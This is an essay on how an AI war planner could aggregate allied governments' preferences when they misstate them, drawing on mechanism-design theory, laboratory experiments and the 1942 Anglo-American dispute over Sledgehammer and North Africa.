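The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that participants may rank the outcomes in any order. That assumption fails when each outcome consists of a plan and a set of payments, because everyone would rather pay less. The theorem therefore does not rule out using payments to make honesty the best policy.

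The drawback is that the planner must not return the 20 to the allies. If it gave each of them an equal share of 6.7, A could gain by claiming −44 instead of −30. The wide plan would still win, by 1, but C's payment would rise to 34, B would have to pay 9, and A's share would rise to 14.3. The money therefore has to leave the alliance, which in this example leaves the allies jointly 5 worse off than if they had adopted the limited plan without asking anyone's preferences.

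A also gets no compensation for its loss of 30, so it might refuse to take part. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) lists both problems as known weaknesses of the pivotal mechanism, the version of the method for yes-or-no decisions. Even when everyone reports honestly, the result can be one that another arrangement would have improved for all participants, and some participants can end up worse off than if they had stayed out.

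The method also does not prevent allies from helping each other cheat, because strategyproofness guarantees only that nobody gains by lying alone. If B claimed +31 instead of +10, A and B together would favour the wide plan by 1, so C's report would no longer change the decision and C would pay nothing. The lie would save C 20 at no cost to B, and C could return the favour later, since allies have many other dealings.

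It is also unclear what C would pay with. Governments could pay money to an outside body, such as a relief agency, as long as none of the allies cared whether the agency received it. But a rich country could pay more easily than a poor one on the front line, so the planner would record the poor country's fear for its survival as a low number.

C might instead pay by providing ammunition, opening its bases or taking on the most dangerous task. This would fit better with how alliances work, but A and B would benefit from such payments, so A would again have a reason to exaggerate. The payment might also change the plan, because an extra brigade from C would make a wide campaign easier.

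A third possibility is to give each government points that it can spend on getting its way but cannot replace. Spending points now would leave C with less influence over later decisions and the other allies with more, so they would again gain from making C spend them. Points also measure value poorly when nobody knows how many decisions remain or whether the alliance will outlast the war, and a government facing defeat would spend all of its points at once.

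### Do people tell the truth when lying does not pay?

Even a strategyproof rule produces honest reports only if people realise that honesty is best, and many participants in laboratory experiments have not realised this. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, tested the pivotal mechanism on groups of five or ten people. According to Homma and colleagues, the experimenters explained the rule, and each participant knew what the project was worth to them but not to the others. Fewer than 10 percent of the bids were truthful. Attiyeh and colleagues reported that the failure was much more expensive than they had expected and that they could not explain it.

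Confusion is probably one reason people don't bid truthfully. Kawagoe and Mori (2001) gave some participants tables showing what they would earn from different combinations of bids, in addition to an explanation of the rule. Homma and colleagues report that 47 percent of bids were truthful with the tables and 16 percent without them.

Kawagoe and Mori also pointed out that, in any particular situation, some false bids do just as well as the truth. In the example above, C gets the same result whether it reports 21, 35 or 1,000. Someone who overbids may therefore never notice the mistake, because overbidding hurts them only in other situations.

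Strategyproof rules can also have many Nash equilibria, including bad ones. Suppose A, B and C all prefer an intensity of 20 but report 10 to a planner that takes the median. No ally can change the result on its own, so none gains by changing its report. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) give such equilibria as one reason strategyproof rules can fail in practice.

*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) compared the pivotal mechanism, which has many equilibria, with a related mechanism that has only one. Participants played in pairs and saw only tables of what each combination of choices would earn them, with no explanation of the rule. Under the mechanism with a single equilibrium, they significantly more often chose the strategy that was best whatever the other person did.

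Hagiwara (2019), in *Double Implementation in Dominant Strategy Equilibria and Ex Post Equilibria*, notes that pairs in the pivotal mechanism often reached an equilibrium even when some of them did not use a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other person does. He suggests that it is easier to find a good reply to what another person is doing than to find a dominant strategy.

The format of the procedure also affects whether people report honestly. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you, but people often don't. In an open auction with a rising price, the best strategy is essentially the same, and people tend to drop out when the price is close to what the object is worth to them.

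A strategyproof rule can lead to better decisions even when reports are imperfect. Homma and colleagues gave pairs of participants a project that cost 20 and was worth 9 to one and 13 to the other, so it was worth doing. They compared the pivotal mechanism with voluntary contributions, where each person offered money and the project went ahead if the offers covered its cost. Pairs carried out the project significantly more often under the pivotal mechanism, but earned a larger share of the possible gains with voluntary contributions. If both had reported honestly under the pivotal mechanism, the first person would have paid 10 for something worth 9 to them.

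Governments might report their preferences more honestly than these participants did, or less. Their analysts could check a proof that honesty is best, and an AI war planner could show each government which plan would follow from each report it might make. But diplomats have spent their careers in negotiations where it often helps to start by asking for more than they want. They may not believe this procedure is different, especially if they cannot inspect the planner's software. A false report is also weak evidence of scheming, since many people in the experiments gave false reports when they had nothing to gain.

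### How often is there something to gain?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that some combination of preferences gives somebody a reason to lie. That combination could be one that never occurs in practice, so several mathematicians have tried to calculate how common such combinations are.

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) covers elections with three options. It proves that a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability if the rule is far from being a dictatorship and from having only two possible winners. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extend this kind of result to three or more options. They assume that every ranking is equally likely and prove a lower bound on the share of situations in which somebody can gain by lying.

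For three allies and three plans, the formula's guaranteed minimum is a share of less than one in 10¹⁵⁰. The result matters mathematically because it shows that opportunities to lie do not become exponentially rare as the numbers of voters and options grow, but it is almost no help in estimating how often a real alliance would face one.

In a small alliance, it is easier to count the cases where an ally can gain by lying. Suppose three allies each name their favourite among three plans, the plan with the most votes wins, and the limited plan wins a three-way tie. Each ally has 6 possible rankings, which gives 216 combinations. If at least two allies share a favourite, nobody can gain by lying. In the 48 combinations where all three favourites differ, the limited plan wins. The ally that prefers the medium plan can then gain by voting for the wide plan if it ranks the limited plan last, and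 the ally that prefers the wide plan can gain by voting for the medium plan under the same condition. At least one of these two allies ranks the limited plan last in 36 of the 48 combinations, so somebody can gain by lying in one-sixth of all 216.

The figure depends on the rule. When the planner averages the allies' ideals, one of them can gain by lying in nearly every case where they disagree, because even a small exaggeration moves the result. The figure also depends on the assumption that all rankings are equally likely, which Conitzer and Walsh call unrealistic. Allies with similar aims would have fewer reasons to lie, while allies split over how to share the danger might have more.

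Large electorates have some protection against strategic voting that alliances lack. Conitzer and Walsh describe a result for a very large class of voting rules, under certain assumptions about how votes are distributed. If the number of strategic voters grows more slowly than the square root of the electorate, their chance of being able to change the outcome falls towards zero. One dishonest voter among a million therefore hardly matters, but in an alliance of three, or even 32, one government is a substantial part of the electorate.

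The difficulty of working out a successful lie gives only limited protection against manipulation, although some researchers have hoped to rely on it. Under certain voting rules, no known method quickly finds a successful lie in every case. But a government choosing among a few plans can try every ranking, because there are only 6 for three plans and 120 for five. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) proved in *The Geometry of Manipulation* that, with four or more options, computational difficulty cannot completely hide opportunities to lie if the rule treats all options alike and is not close to a dictatorship. Conitzer and Walsh cite tests in which a computer quickly found successful lies in elections with hundreds of candidates, under a rule that is hard to manipulate in the worst case.

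Opportunities to lie can do damage even when the best plan wins. Conitzer and Walsh observe that once people vote strategically, nobody can tell how popular the losing options were. An alliance at war will probably have to revise its plan within weeks, and would then have no reliable record of which compromises its members had been willing to accept.

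## Could a very capable planner see through the exaggeration?

In the experiments people often misreported in predictable ways, so a capable AI war planner might learn to predict how governments will do it. It could then act like an experienced diplomat who hears an ally's opening demand and quietly takes something off. For this to solve the problem, four things have to be true:

1. The planner has an accurate model of each principal, covering what it might want and how it behaves when it has a reason to misreport.
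2. From that model, the planner can predict what the principal would report for each thing it might want.
3. When the actual report arrives, the planner can work backwards from it to what the principal really wants.
4. The principals keep reporting in the same way after they learn that the planner does this.

A planner with good data might manage the first two. The others are a problem even under simple averaging. Suppose A, B and C want intensities of 20, 60 and 90 but report 0, 80 and 100. The planner can infer what B wants, because a government that expects 0 and 100 from A and C asks for 80 only if it wants 60. But A would report 0 whether it wanted 5 or 55, and C would report 100 whether it wanted 65 or 95. The planner can predict both reports perfectly and still infer only that A wants less than 60 and C wants more than 60.

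The principals would also adapt. If the planner reads a 0 from A as 20 but takes a 5 at face value, A will report 5. However the planner interprets the reports, A will look for the one that brings the plan closest to 20. If the planner knew from other evidence that A wanted 20, it would not need A's report, and its success would depend on how good that evidence was.

### Letting the planner do the lying

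If the planner can work out how each government would misreport, it could offer to do the misreporting for them. This is the idea behind the revelation principle, which holds that if a rule achieves an outcome when people misreport in equilibrium, another rule can achieve the same outcome with honest reports. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) traces the first version of the principle to Gibbard's 1973 paper and credits several economists, including Roger Myerson in 1979, with extending it to people who are unsure of each other's preferences.

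In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) explains the proof by imagining a trustworthy mediator who receives everyone's reports in confidence. The mediator works out the false report that each person would have sent under the original rule, applies the rule to those reports and recommends the result. Nobody gains by lying to the mediator, because the mediator already tells the lie that suits them best. If they had a better lie, they would have used it under the original rule.

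In the averaging example, the allies would honestly report 20, 60 and 90. The planner would convert these to 0, 80 and 100, average them and recommend 60. This is the same plan that lying produced, whereas the average of the honest reports is 56.7. An alliance that chose averaging to give every government's wishes equal weight would still not get equal weight, even though the reports are now honest.

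This procedure is one of Moulin's medians, with fixed ballots at 33.3 and 66.7 added to the three real ones, so honesty is best here whatever the others report. In general, the revelation principle guarantees only that honesty is best if everyone else is honest too.

The principle also limits what the diplomat's method can achieve. A planner that predicts lies and corrects for them is still a procedure for turning reports into a plan. Once governments have adapted to it, a rule that made honesty worthwhile could produce the same results. If no such rule can produce the plan the alliance wants, the planner can't produce it by decoding reports, however skilled it is.

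Making honesty worthwhile can require a mediator to block some good sales, as one of Myerson's examples shows. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each value is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. If the mediator always splits the difference between the reported values, a seller who values the object at $0 expects to make $30 by being honest and $45 by claiming $80. Among the plans that make honesty worthwhile and treat buyer and seller alike, the one that makes trade most likely blocks the sale one time in six when the seller reports $80 or the buyer reports $20, but not both. Overall, a worthwhile sale is lost in one of every twelve negotiations.

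In those cases both sides have told the truth, so the mediator knows that some price would suit them both, but it must still block the sale to keep the reports honest. If it let every such sale go through at the same prices, a seller who values the object at $0 would expect $40 from lying and $35 from honesty.

### What happens to an honest answer

Commitment is the planner's ability to bind itself in advance to using reports only in a stated way. The revelation principle assumes this ability, which greater intelligence does not provide. A planner that cared about its principals might even find it harder to let an alliance fall apart when it knew of a plan they would all accept.

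A war planner would also have to revise its plans. Suppose the alliance asks each government for its real limit, promising to use the answers only to check that everyone can accept an intensity of 60. A truthfully answers that it could accept 80. A month later the war is going badly, and the planner looks for room to escalate and can use A's answer to find it. If A had expected this, it would have given a lower figure.

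Doval and Skreta (2018) describe the general problem in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*. A designer who sees a person's truthful report knows that person's preferences from then on. Anyone who expects the designer to act on that knowledge later may have a reason to lie now. Doval and Skreta therefore treat both the decision and how much the designer learns as part of the design.

In *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, Bester and Strausz (2001) showed that when only one party has private information, a designer who cannot fully commit may still do best by asking that party directly for its preferences. Telling the truth can be one of the party's best replies, but the party may sometimes lie, which keeps the designer unsure.

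With several informed parties, as in an alliance, even this weaker result fails. *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Evans and Reiche, 2007) shows that payments agreed in advance can restore it if only one party has private information, but not if two do. In the paper's example, the second party reveals its preferences only because the decision maker remains partly uncertain about the first. Likewise, one ally may report its preferences honestly to the planner only if another ally's report is vague.

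It also matters who else sees the reports, because the ally that hosted the planner might be able to read what the others had told it. In Myerson's example, a seller who values the object at $0 and learns that the buyer has admitted valuing it at $100 would make $66.67 on average by lying and $50 by being honest. If C hosted the planner and could see that A would accept 80, it could press for 80 in the next round of talks. A would conceal its limit even if it only suspected that C was looking.

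A mediator can help by withholding some information from the decision maker. *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (2026) uses a trustworthy mediator for a seller who cannot commit to how hard she will work after an auction. The mediator runs the auction and controls what becomes public afterwards, so bidders can again report directly and honestly. Governments would have to trust the mediator, though, because no court above them could enforce its promises. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, note that arbitration with enforceable decisions is usually not feasible in international disputes.

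In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested a mediator that was committed to its rules, because it was a computer running a fixed program that the participants knew about. Pairs of people had to divide a resource, and each person was secretly either strong or weak. If they failed to agree, the resource shrank, and a strong player facing a weak one took everything left. The researchers used the program that should, in theory, make peace most likely. To discourage weak players from posing as strong, it sometimes refused to mediate when somebody claimed strength. Its recommendations could also leave players unsure how strong their opponent was.

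People were significantly more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to their opponent, but they reached peaceful agreements no more often. One reason was that the best theoretical outcome was fragile, because once a few players lied, it made sense for others to reject some of the computer's recommendations. The participants were opponents, so the result applies only loosely to allies. Still, even with the commitment that an alliance's planner would lack, the computer did not turn more honest messages into better outcomes.

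### How much can an ally with slightly different aims convey?

Suppose one ally knows how many of the alliance's 100 air-defence batteries its cities need, and the planner does not. To the planner, every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The planner wants to send exactly what the cities need, because other allies could use the rest, but this ally always wants five more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between what it wants and what the planner sends. The ally cannot prove its need, and the planner has not committed to anything.

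If the planner believed whatever it heard, the ally would add five to its real need. If the planner then subtracted five, the ally would add ten, and so on. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium the ally reveals only which of several ranges its need falls into. If need is measured from 0 to 100 and the disagreement is five, there can be at most three ranges, with cut-offs at 13.3 and 46.7.

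| Batteries the cities need | What the ally can credibly say | Batteries the planner sends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13.3 | "a few" | 6.7 |
| 13.3 to 46.7 | "some" | 30 |
| 46.7 to 100 | "many" | 73.3 |

The planner sends the midpoint of each range because that is its best guess. An ally at a cut-off must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or it would switch. An ally that needs 13.3 batteries wants 18.3, which is halfway between 6.7 and 30. One that needs 46.7 wants 51.7, which is halfway between 30 and 73.3. For this to hold at every cut-off, each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the 5-battery disagreement, or 20 batteries. A fourth message would not fit, because even if the first range had no length, the other three would need 20, 40 and 60 batteries, a total of 120, and only 100 are available.

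A more intelligent planner would not learn any more from this ally, because the planner in the model already draws every correct inference from what it hears. The difference in aims limits how much it can learn. If the ally wanted only one extra battery, seven different messages would be possible. With ten extra, there would be two. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives a worked example of the two-message case, with the cut-off between the messages at 0.3. If the ally wanted 25 more than it needed, a single message could not tell the planner anything. Even allies with the same aims can fail to communicate, because if the planner ignores all messages, the ally has no reason to choose them carefully.

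The planner would gain far more from being able to commit to a binding rule than from being more intelligent. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares the best results of talking, of a mediator who can only recommend, and of an arbitrator whose decision is binding. Applied to the battery example, its formulas give the planner a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 29 batteries with no message and 12.6 with the three messages. A mediator reduces the error so slightly that it still rounds to 12.6, while a binding rule reduces it to 4.8.

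The best binding rule is to give the ally whatever it asks for, up to 95 batteries. The ally then asks for five more than it needs. The planner can see through this exaggeration, but it does best by promising to send the extra five anyway. If it ever held them back, the ally would ask for more next time, and the two would go back to three vague messages.

An ally may be able to convey more by comparing its needs. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) describes cases in which someone can credibly say which of two quantities is larger but not how large either is. If a government wanted too much of everything, the planner might still believe it when it said that its port needed more protection than its capital.

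### When the planner discounts everything it hears

The planner in the battery example had a slightly different goal from the ally's. Allies also exaggerate to a planner whose only goal is the best result for all of them together. Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, studied a decision maker with this goal who hears from several people and cannot commit to a rule. Each person's ideal is private and equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale, and their loss again grows with the square of the distance between the result and that ideal. Kawamura proved that with two or more people there is no equilibrium in which everyone reveals their exact ideal, because each wants to pull the result away from the expected average of the others.

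With three allies and a scale from 0 to 100, even in the most informative equilibrium every ally with an ideal below about 45 sends the same low message, and every ally with an ideal above about 55 sends the same high one. Only allies with ideals near the middle can be more precise. The planner knows this, so it reads the low message as 22.5 and the high one as 77.5. A sends the low message, while B, which wants 60, and C, which wants 90, both send the high one. The planner therefore chooses (22.5 + 77.5 + 77.5) / 3, or about 59. That is close to the average of the allies' true ideals, but the planner has overestimated B's ideal by 17.5 and underestimated C's by 12.5.

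The discount is correct on average but unfair to C, which really does want an intense campaign and has no way to convey that. With 32 allies the problem is worse, because every ally outside about 49.6 to 50.4 would send one of the two extreme messages. Kawamura found that yes-or-no questions are less vulnerable to this problem. If the planner asks only whether each ally wants more or less than 50, A can answer "less" but not "much less", so the planner can take each answer at face value, though it learns little from it.

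Discounting red lines is riskier than discounting aims, because a planner that ignores a real red line may lose an ally. Suppose again that the plan would be at 56.7 and A claims it will accept nothing above 40. If the claim is false, ignoring it reduces the three allies' total loss from 90 to 73.3. If the claim is true, ignoring it makes A walk out, and there is no joint plan. B and C then lose 60 each and A loses 20, the same as it would lose at its real limit, so the total rises to 140. A planner that wants the lowest total loss should therefore ignore the claim only if it is more than 75 percent sure that A is lying.

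In this example, as many as three in four such red lines could be false, and a planner that knew this would still be right to respect them all. If it announced that it would ignore them, governments would have no reason to invent any. The remaining red lines would all be real, and ignoring those would break up the alliance.

### Votes, deployments, spending and spying

A planner could check what its principals tell it against how their parliaments voted on past wars, where they sent troops, what they spent money on and what intelligence services know about them. It could also compare two allies' answers about facts they both know, such as how many shells a shared depot holds. But only a government itself can know how willing it is to compromise, and even it may not know.

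A government's past actions are often better evidence of what it will do than of what it won't. Sobel gives the example of a pianist who can prove by playing that she has at least a certain level of skill, but can't prove that she has no more, since she might be holding back. A government that once sent pilots against heavy air defences has shown that it was willing to do so. One that has always refused may have a real red line, or it may have found that refusing worked. The planner can therefore use a record of deployments to expose some invented red lines, but not to confirm that a red line is real.

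Actions that require sacrifice are more informative than words if the sacrifice is smaller for those who mean it. A government that values a port highly will give up more to defend it than one that is pretending. But in the standard models Sobel describes, everyone except those with the least to show has to give up more than they otherwise would to set themselves apart from imitators. If a planner judged a government's interest in a port by how many ships it stationed there, even governments that cared about the port would send more ships than its defence required.

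Others would produce evidence that took them little effort, such as a parliamentary resolution, an exercise near the port or a minister's televised declaration that the government will never accept a certain kind of strike. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied communication that combines messages that can be falsified without penalty with messages that carry a penalty for falsification. As the penalty becomes small, the model comes arbitrarily close to one with only the first kind of message. The most trustworthy evidence would probably date from before anybody expected a planner to read it, but it would become less useful as governments changed and new wars raised new questions.

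Spying on allies avoids some of this, since ministers do not write their private notes to influence the planner. An intercepted message might reveal that a cabinet had privately agreed to a plan it was publicly refusing. But if ministers knew that the alliance's planner used such material, they would write less down or plant misleading notes. An ally that discovered the spying might also stop sharing information.

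The planner would also detect exaggeration more easily in some allies than in others, because some have open parliaments and talkative officials, while others keep secrets well. A planner that can detect exaggeration in only some of its principals shifts the plan towards the others. Suppose it knew that A would really accept up to 80 but could not tell whether C's claim of "nothing below 70" was true. Only C's bluff would work, so the plan would be at 70 and A would lose 50 points, more than the 45 it lost on average when both could bluff and neither knew what the other would do.

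Sometimes a principal has no settled preference for the planner to find. In a coalition cabinet, some ministers might accept air strikes near a city while others would resign over them, and none of them might know which side would win. The planner could read every document they had written and still not know what the cabinet wanted. It could predict how the argument would end, but predicting that the cabinet would probably agree is not the same as having its agreement. If the planner left the strikes out because it expected a refusal, the ministers might never have the argument that would have settled what their government wanted.

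## How have allies misstated their aims and limits in past wars?

It is hard to show that an ally misstated what it wanted, because historians need to know both what its government told its partners and what it privately thought, and governments keep their private papers closed for decades. The dispute between the United States and Britain over where to fight in 1942 is unusually well documented because both countries have opened their files and several of the people involved wrote memoirs or gave interviews. The two governments had to combine their separate wishes into one plan that drew on the same ships and landing craft, which is the job an AI war planner would have.

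### What London left out in April 1942

In April 1942 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, flew to London with a plan for defeating Germany. *The Principle of Concentration in the British Isles* (Matloff and Snell, 1953), a chapter of the US Army's official history, says that American troops would gather in Britain and cross the English Channel with the British around 1 April 1943, in a force of 48 divisions and 5,800 combat aircraft. A second plan, code-named Sledgehammer, was for a smaller landing in France in the autumn of 1942 if the Soviet Union was about to collapse or Germany suddenly weakened. The available landing craft could sustain only about five divisions for this landing, half of them British.

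The British chiefs of staff accepted the proposal on 14 April, and Winston Churchill, the prime minister, formally accepted it that evening. The one reservation the British stated was that they had to hold Egypt and the Indian Ocean. Churchill had a broader reservation that he did not disclose. He wrote in his memoirs that he had not believed Sledgehammer would prove feasible, and had seen the American proposal as one more option alongside the landings he wanted in North Africa and possibly Norway. He had welcomed it because he feared that the United States might otherwise keep directing its main effort to the Pacific.

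Churchill concealed his intentions without needing to say anything false, because the British had agreed only to start planning an emergency landing, not to carry one out. He had a motive, since his agreement would bring American troops to Britain. Stoler (2015), a historian who edited Marshall's papers, writes that Churchill and his chiefs of staff never intended to launch a landing they considered suicidal. The most direct evidence comes from Churchill's memoirs, which he published years later, when he had good reason to show that he had been right about 1942. But British papers from June and July 1942 support the same conclusion.

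Candour might have led to exactly what he feared. In *The Elimination of the Alternatives*, their chapter on July and August 1942, Matloff and Snell suggest that if the British had refused in April even to plan for a landing that year, Marshall's department could have joined the US Navy in advising President Franklin Roosevelt not to take forces away from the Pacific. Dwight Eisenhower, then a planner on Marshall's staff, had already written in March that unless the Allies adopted the plan for invading France, the United States should turn its back on the eastern Atlantic and go all out against Japan.

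The Americans were not completely deceived. Marshall reported home that many if not most of the participants had "reservations regarding this or that". His staff had also seen a British study that considered an invasion possible in 1943, but only if Germany had already weakened severely. In Washington, a committee of American and British planners had just concluded that the Allies could not put enough troops ashore for an invasion in 1942.

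But Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, had suggested taking the plan straight to Britain's leaders instead of to the British officers in Washington. At the London meetings the two sides discussed general strategy and paid little attention to the ships and landing craft on which the plan depended. Matloff and Snell argue that an agreement reached without fully analyzing the two sides' differences could break down whenever somebody raised those differences again. The lack of detail also made it easy for Churchill to conceal his doubts, because a detailed discussion of how five divisions would get ashore and stay there would have forced him to either voice them or lie about them.

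### How the reservation came out

Churchill began to reveal his doubts on a visit to Washington in June. Marshall spoke to him on 19 June and sent word to Roosevelt that the prime minister was pessimistic about the build-up for France and interested in North Africa and Norway, according to documents published by the Marshall Foundation (2020). The next day Churchill (1942), in *Prime Minister Churchill to President Roosevelt*, still wrote that the Allies were "bound to persevere" with the preparations. But that month he set two conditions, which his War Cabinet generally approved. There should be no substantial landing in France in 1942 unless the troops were going to stay, and none unless failure in Russia had demoralised the Germans.

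Matloff and Snell note that this left the British chiefs of staff with authority to prepare an operation that their government evidently did not intend to launch. They learned that the preparations would require about 250,000 tons of shipping, every landing craft in the British Isles and every instructor trained in landing operations, which would slow training for 1943. But the preparations would also keep the Germans guessing and serve as a rehearsal. The chiefs told the War Cabinet that, if they were free agents, they could not recommend going ahead.

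Concealment had required little of Britain in April, when it only had to agree to a plan. By July it had to tie up ships and landing craft to keep the plan going, and on 8 July London told Washington that it would not mount Sledgehammer. The War Cabinet hoped the Americans would agree to invade North Africa instead. According to Stoler, Churchill wrote to Roosevelt the same day that this had been the president's own "commanding idea" all along.

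An AI war planner that took Britain's April answer at face value would have spent three months scheduling shipping and training around a landing that Britain did not expect to make. A planner that suspected this would still have needed to know how strong Britain's reservation was, and even Marshall, who had been in the room, did not know that.

### Marshall and King propose the Pacific

At a meeting of the American chiefs of staff on 10 July, Marshall responded that if they had to accept the British position, the United States should turn to the Pacific and seek a decisive victory over Japan. Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Navy and already wanted more forces for the Pacific, readily agreed. In a joint memorandum, they asked Roosevelt to press Churchill for full support of the plan for France, and recommended the Pacific if the United States was to do anything else.

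Marshall was more open about his purpose in a memorandum of his own. As Matloff and Snell quote it, his object was "again to force the British" to agree to concentrate on Germany. If that proved impossible, he wanted to turn to the Pacific immediately. In May, when commanders in the Pacific were asking for reinforcements, he had similarly argued that Roosevelt should either put the build-up in Britain first or abandon it completely.

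Roosevelt asked for the details of the Pacific plan by that afternoon's plane. The chiefs had to admit that no such plan existed, but they described what a change would involve:

- Of the 52 air groups intended for Britain, only 18 would still go there.
- Only two army divisions would cross the North Atlantic to Britain.
- The number of troops the Allies could ship overseas each month would fall from 100,000 to about 40,000, because the distances were greater and the Pacific had few developed bases.

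Even the figure of 40,000 depended on all the shipping set aside for the build-up in Britain being available for the Pacific, and half of that shipping was British. Marshall and King were proposing to pressure Britain with a plan that would work much less well without British ships.

Roosevelt rejected their proposal on 14 July. He wrote in a memorandum that it was "exactly what Germany hoped the United States would do following Pearl Harbor". He argued that it would use American troops only on "a lot of islands" whose capture would not affect the world situation that year or the next, and that it would not help Russia or the Near East. He signed as commander in chief, which he seldom did. Thomas reproduces the full memorandum in *Roosevelt, Commander in Chief*. Roosevelt also objected to giving the British any ultimatum and, according to Stoler, compared the idea to "taking up your dishes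 and going away".

Roosevelt then sent Marshall, King and Hopkins to London to agree on an operation within a week. They were to press for Sledgehammer first and, if it was out of the question, find another place for American ground troops to fight in 1942. From 20 to 22 July they argued for seizing a foothold around Cherbourg and holding it permanently. This met Churchill's condition that the troops should stay, but his chiefs of staff replied that a permanent landing was impossible. Matloff and Snell write that the British government had set a condition its own military advisers believed nobody could meet.

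That condition was in effect a red line that ruled out every version of the plan. It may have been sincere, since landing troops and then losing them would have been a disaster. But a government that says "only if we can stay" sounds more willing than one that says "no", even when it knows that either answer rules out the plan.

Once the talks had failed, Roosevelt listed five alternatives, with North Africa at the top. On 24 July the two countries' chiefs of staff agreed to prepare a landing there but to leave the final decision until 15 September, when they would know more about the fighting in Russia. Marshall and King wanted the agreement to state that North Africa would probably rule out an invasion of France in 1943. Hopkins worried that officers lower down might delay unless the orders were precise, and asked Roosevelt to set a date for the landing. Roosevelt named 30 October as the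 latest date and ignored the rest of the agreement. On 30 July Marshall argued that nobody had yet made a final decision, and that evening Roosevelt announced that he had made it. American and British troops landed in Morocco and Algeria on 8 November.

### Was the Pacific proposal a bluff?

Nobody doubts that Marshall's first choice was France. If he was bluffing, he misstated his second choice.

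| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall, if he meant it | France | Pacific | North Africa |
| Marshall, if he was bluffing | France | North Africa | Pacific |
| Roosevelt | France | North Africa | Pacific |

Marshall would have written the same memorandum in either case, so the text alone cannot settle the matter.

Roosevelt thought the proposal was a bluff. He called it "something of a red herring" and said he thoroughly understood its purpose. Stoler reports that Marshall later told his biographer that King had been serious about the Pacific but that he himself had not. The lack of a plan also suggests a bluff, and so do some questions Marshall asked his staff on 13 July, as if preparing to bargain. He asked which parts of the Pacific plan they might give up to provide more for Britain, and whether the United States could send more divisions to Britain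 if the British supplied the ships.

*War Department Draft of Instructions for London Conference*, which Marshall's staff wrote for Roosevelt on 15 July 1942, proposed that preparations for 1943 should continue if Sledgehammer proved impossible. It listed an all-out effort against Japan only among the subjects to discuss if Russia collapsed. This adds less evidence than it first appears to, because Roosevelt had rejected the Pacific proposal the day before and the staff could hardly have asked him to sign anything stronger.

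There is better evidence that Marshall meant it. Eisenhower had recommended the Pacific as the fallback in March, in a memorandum for Marshall that was not part of any negotiation with the British. On 14 July the head of army supply, Brehon Somervell, worked out how to move 40 air groups and 12 divisions to the war against Japan over the next nine months. That afternoon Marshall read Roosevelt's rejection to the American chiefs of staff. According to notes by Albert Wedemeyer, one of Marshall's planners, everyone still agreed that the Pacific should be the alternative if the British would not commit to France. They had no one to bluff, because Roosevelt had already said no and the British were not at the meeting.

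The choice also suited Marshall's department because, as Matloff and Snell explain, it wanted to commit most of the army to one main front at a time. The department expected to have to fight Japan in strength eventually, so troops sent to the Pacific would at least be doing necessary work, whereas a Mediterranean campaign would open an additional front.

Stoler calls the proposal "an obvious bluff" when describing Roosevelt's reaction, but adds in a note that Marshall was "deadly serious". Marshall and his staff believed that Russia would collapse if the Allies did not cross the Channel, leaving the Allies no chance of defeating Germany. An earlier article, *The 'Pacific-First' Alternative in American World War II Strategy* (Stoler, 1980), also treats Marshall and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, as supporters of the shift.

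Marshall's later denial deserves less weight than the papers of July 1942 because his memory of such matters was patchy. In the Marshall Foundation's *Marshall Interviews* (2014), his biographer asks whether he had mainly wanted to push operations in the Pacific or to stop the British from "nibbling". Marshall recalled neither motive, though the question may have concerned a later dispute. Most likely, he sincerely preferred the Pacific to North Africa and used that preference as a threat. If so, he did not misreport, since he stated in July what he would do if he did not get his way. Churchill, by contrast, had hidden a reservation in April.

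He did admit to some insincerity on other occasions. In the Marshall Foundation's *Interview Notes* (2014), from November 1956, he recalled sending about fifteen heavy bombers to Britain at a time when he had to certify any transfer of weapons. He believed that defending Britain was part of defending America, but he told the press that the purpose was to test the aircraft. "I was a trifle insincere," he said. The British then found so many faults in the bombers that the transfer did prove useful as a test.

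Marshall also described how Field Marshal Sir John Dill, Britain's senior officer in Washington, collected his reactions to Churchill's proposals. Dill would read a proposal aloud without mentioning that Churchill wanted Marshall's opinion, and write down the answer, including the curses. Then he would admit what the notes were for, and the two men would strengthen the language before Dill sent it to London. Marshall did not say whether the stronger version overstated his views. But Churchill received what looked like a frank first reaction after Marshall and Churchill's own representative had edited it for effect.

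### What came of the bargaining

The Americans never properly put the threat to the British. Dill warned London that the Americans were likely to turn to the Pacific, but Churchill ignored the point in his reply. He wrote that if Roosevelt decided against North Africa, both countries would remain motionless in 1942 and concentrate on invading France in 1943.

An ultimatum might have failed even if Roosevelt had approved it. The landing in France needed a large British force, and Marshall himself insisted that it could not succeed without wholehearted British support. As Matloff and Snell remark, a threat was a poor way to get such support from a proud ally. An AI war planner could face the same problem if it treated forces a government offered under pressure as equal to those offered willingly.

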